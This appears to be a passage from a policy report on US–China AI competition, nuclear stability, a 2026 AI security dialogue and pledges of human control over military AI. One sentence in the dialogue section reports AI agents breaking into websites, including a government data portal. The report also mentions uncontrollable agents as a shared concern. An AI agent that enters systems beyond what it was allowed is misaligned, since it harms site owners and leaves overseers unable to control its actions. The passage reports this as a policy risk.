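The nuclear problem depends less on pass-through. American forces would use satellites, other sensors and image-recognition programs to look for a launcher, and distilling Claude would not help China hide it. Equality in AI would make Chinese missiles harder to find only if China used its own AI for concealment. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI could protect the country's nuclear forces. Two equally advanced countries might each fear that the other could destroy its missiles. Chips may matter more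 here than model outputs. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told Buckley that the American advantage in advanced chips adds to Beijing's concern.

### The US–China AI dialogue

On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, they agreed on regular AI talks, and Bessent said he wanted a communication line for incidents. He planned to define shared procedures for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

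The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and neither quoted passage defines an incident. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI.

The channel could be useful if an AI agent does something that looks like an act of war. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. Such assurance matters more if the weaker side already expects sabotage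 or a first strike.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, so it rests on Bessent's account.

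The same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timetable and did not mention cuts to their arsenals, which China has long resisted because its own is smaller. They also did not discuss AI in nuclear weapons, according to UDN. The US lead makes Trump more comfortable with AI talks, but it may also hinder nuclear talks. Actualno reports that fear for its arsenal could make Beijing less willing to accept nuclear limits.

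Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). No official talks on the subject followed. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate that the two countries still have to work out what keeping a person in the loop means. For example, a leader who has 90 seconds to approve a machine's assessment is formally in control but has no time to check it.

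By late November, the dialogue appeared to have held no formal session other than the leaders' own meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Even a precise written promise of human control would not address the main fear in the Chinese studies, because a human president could still order a first strike on missiles that AI had found.
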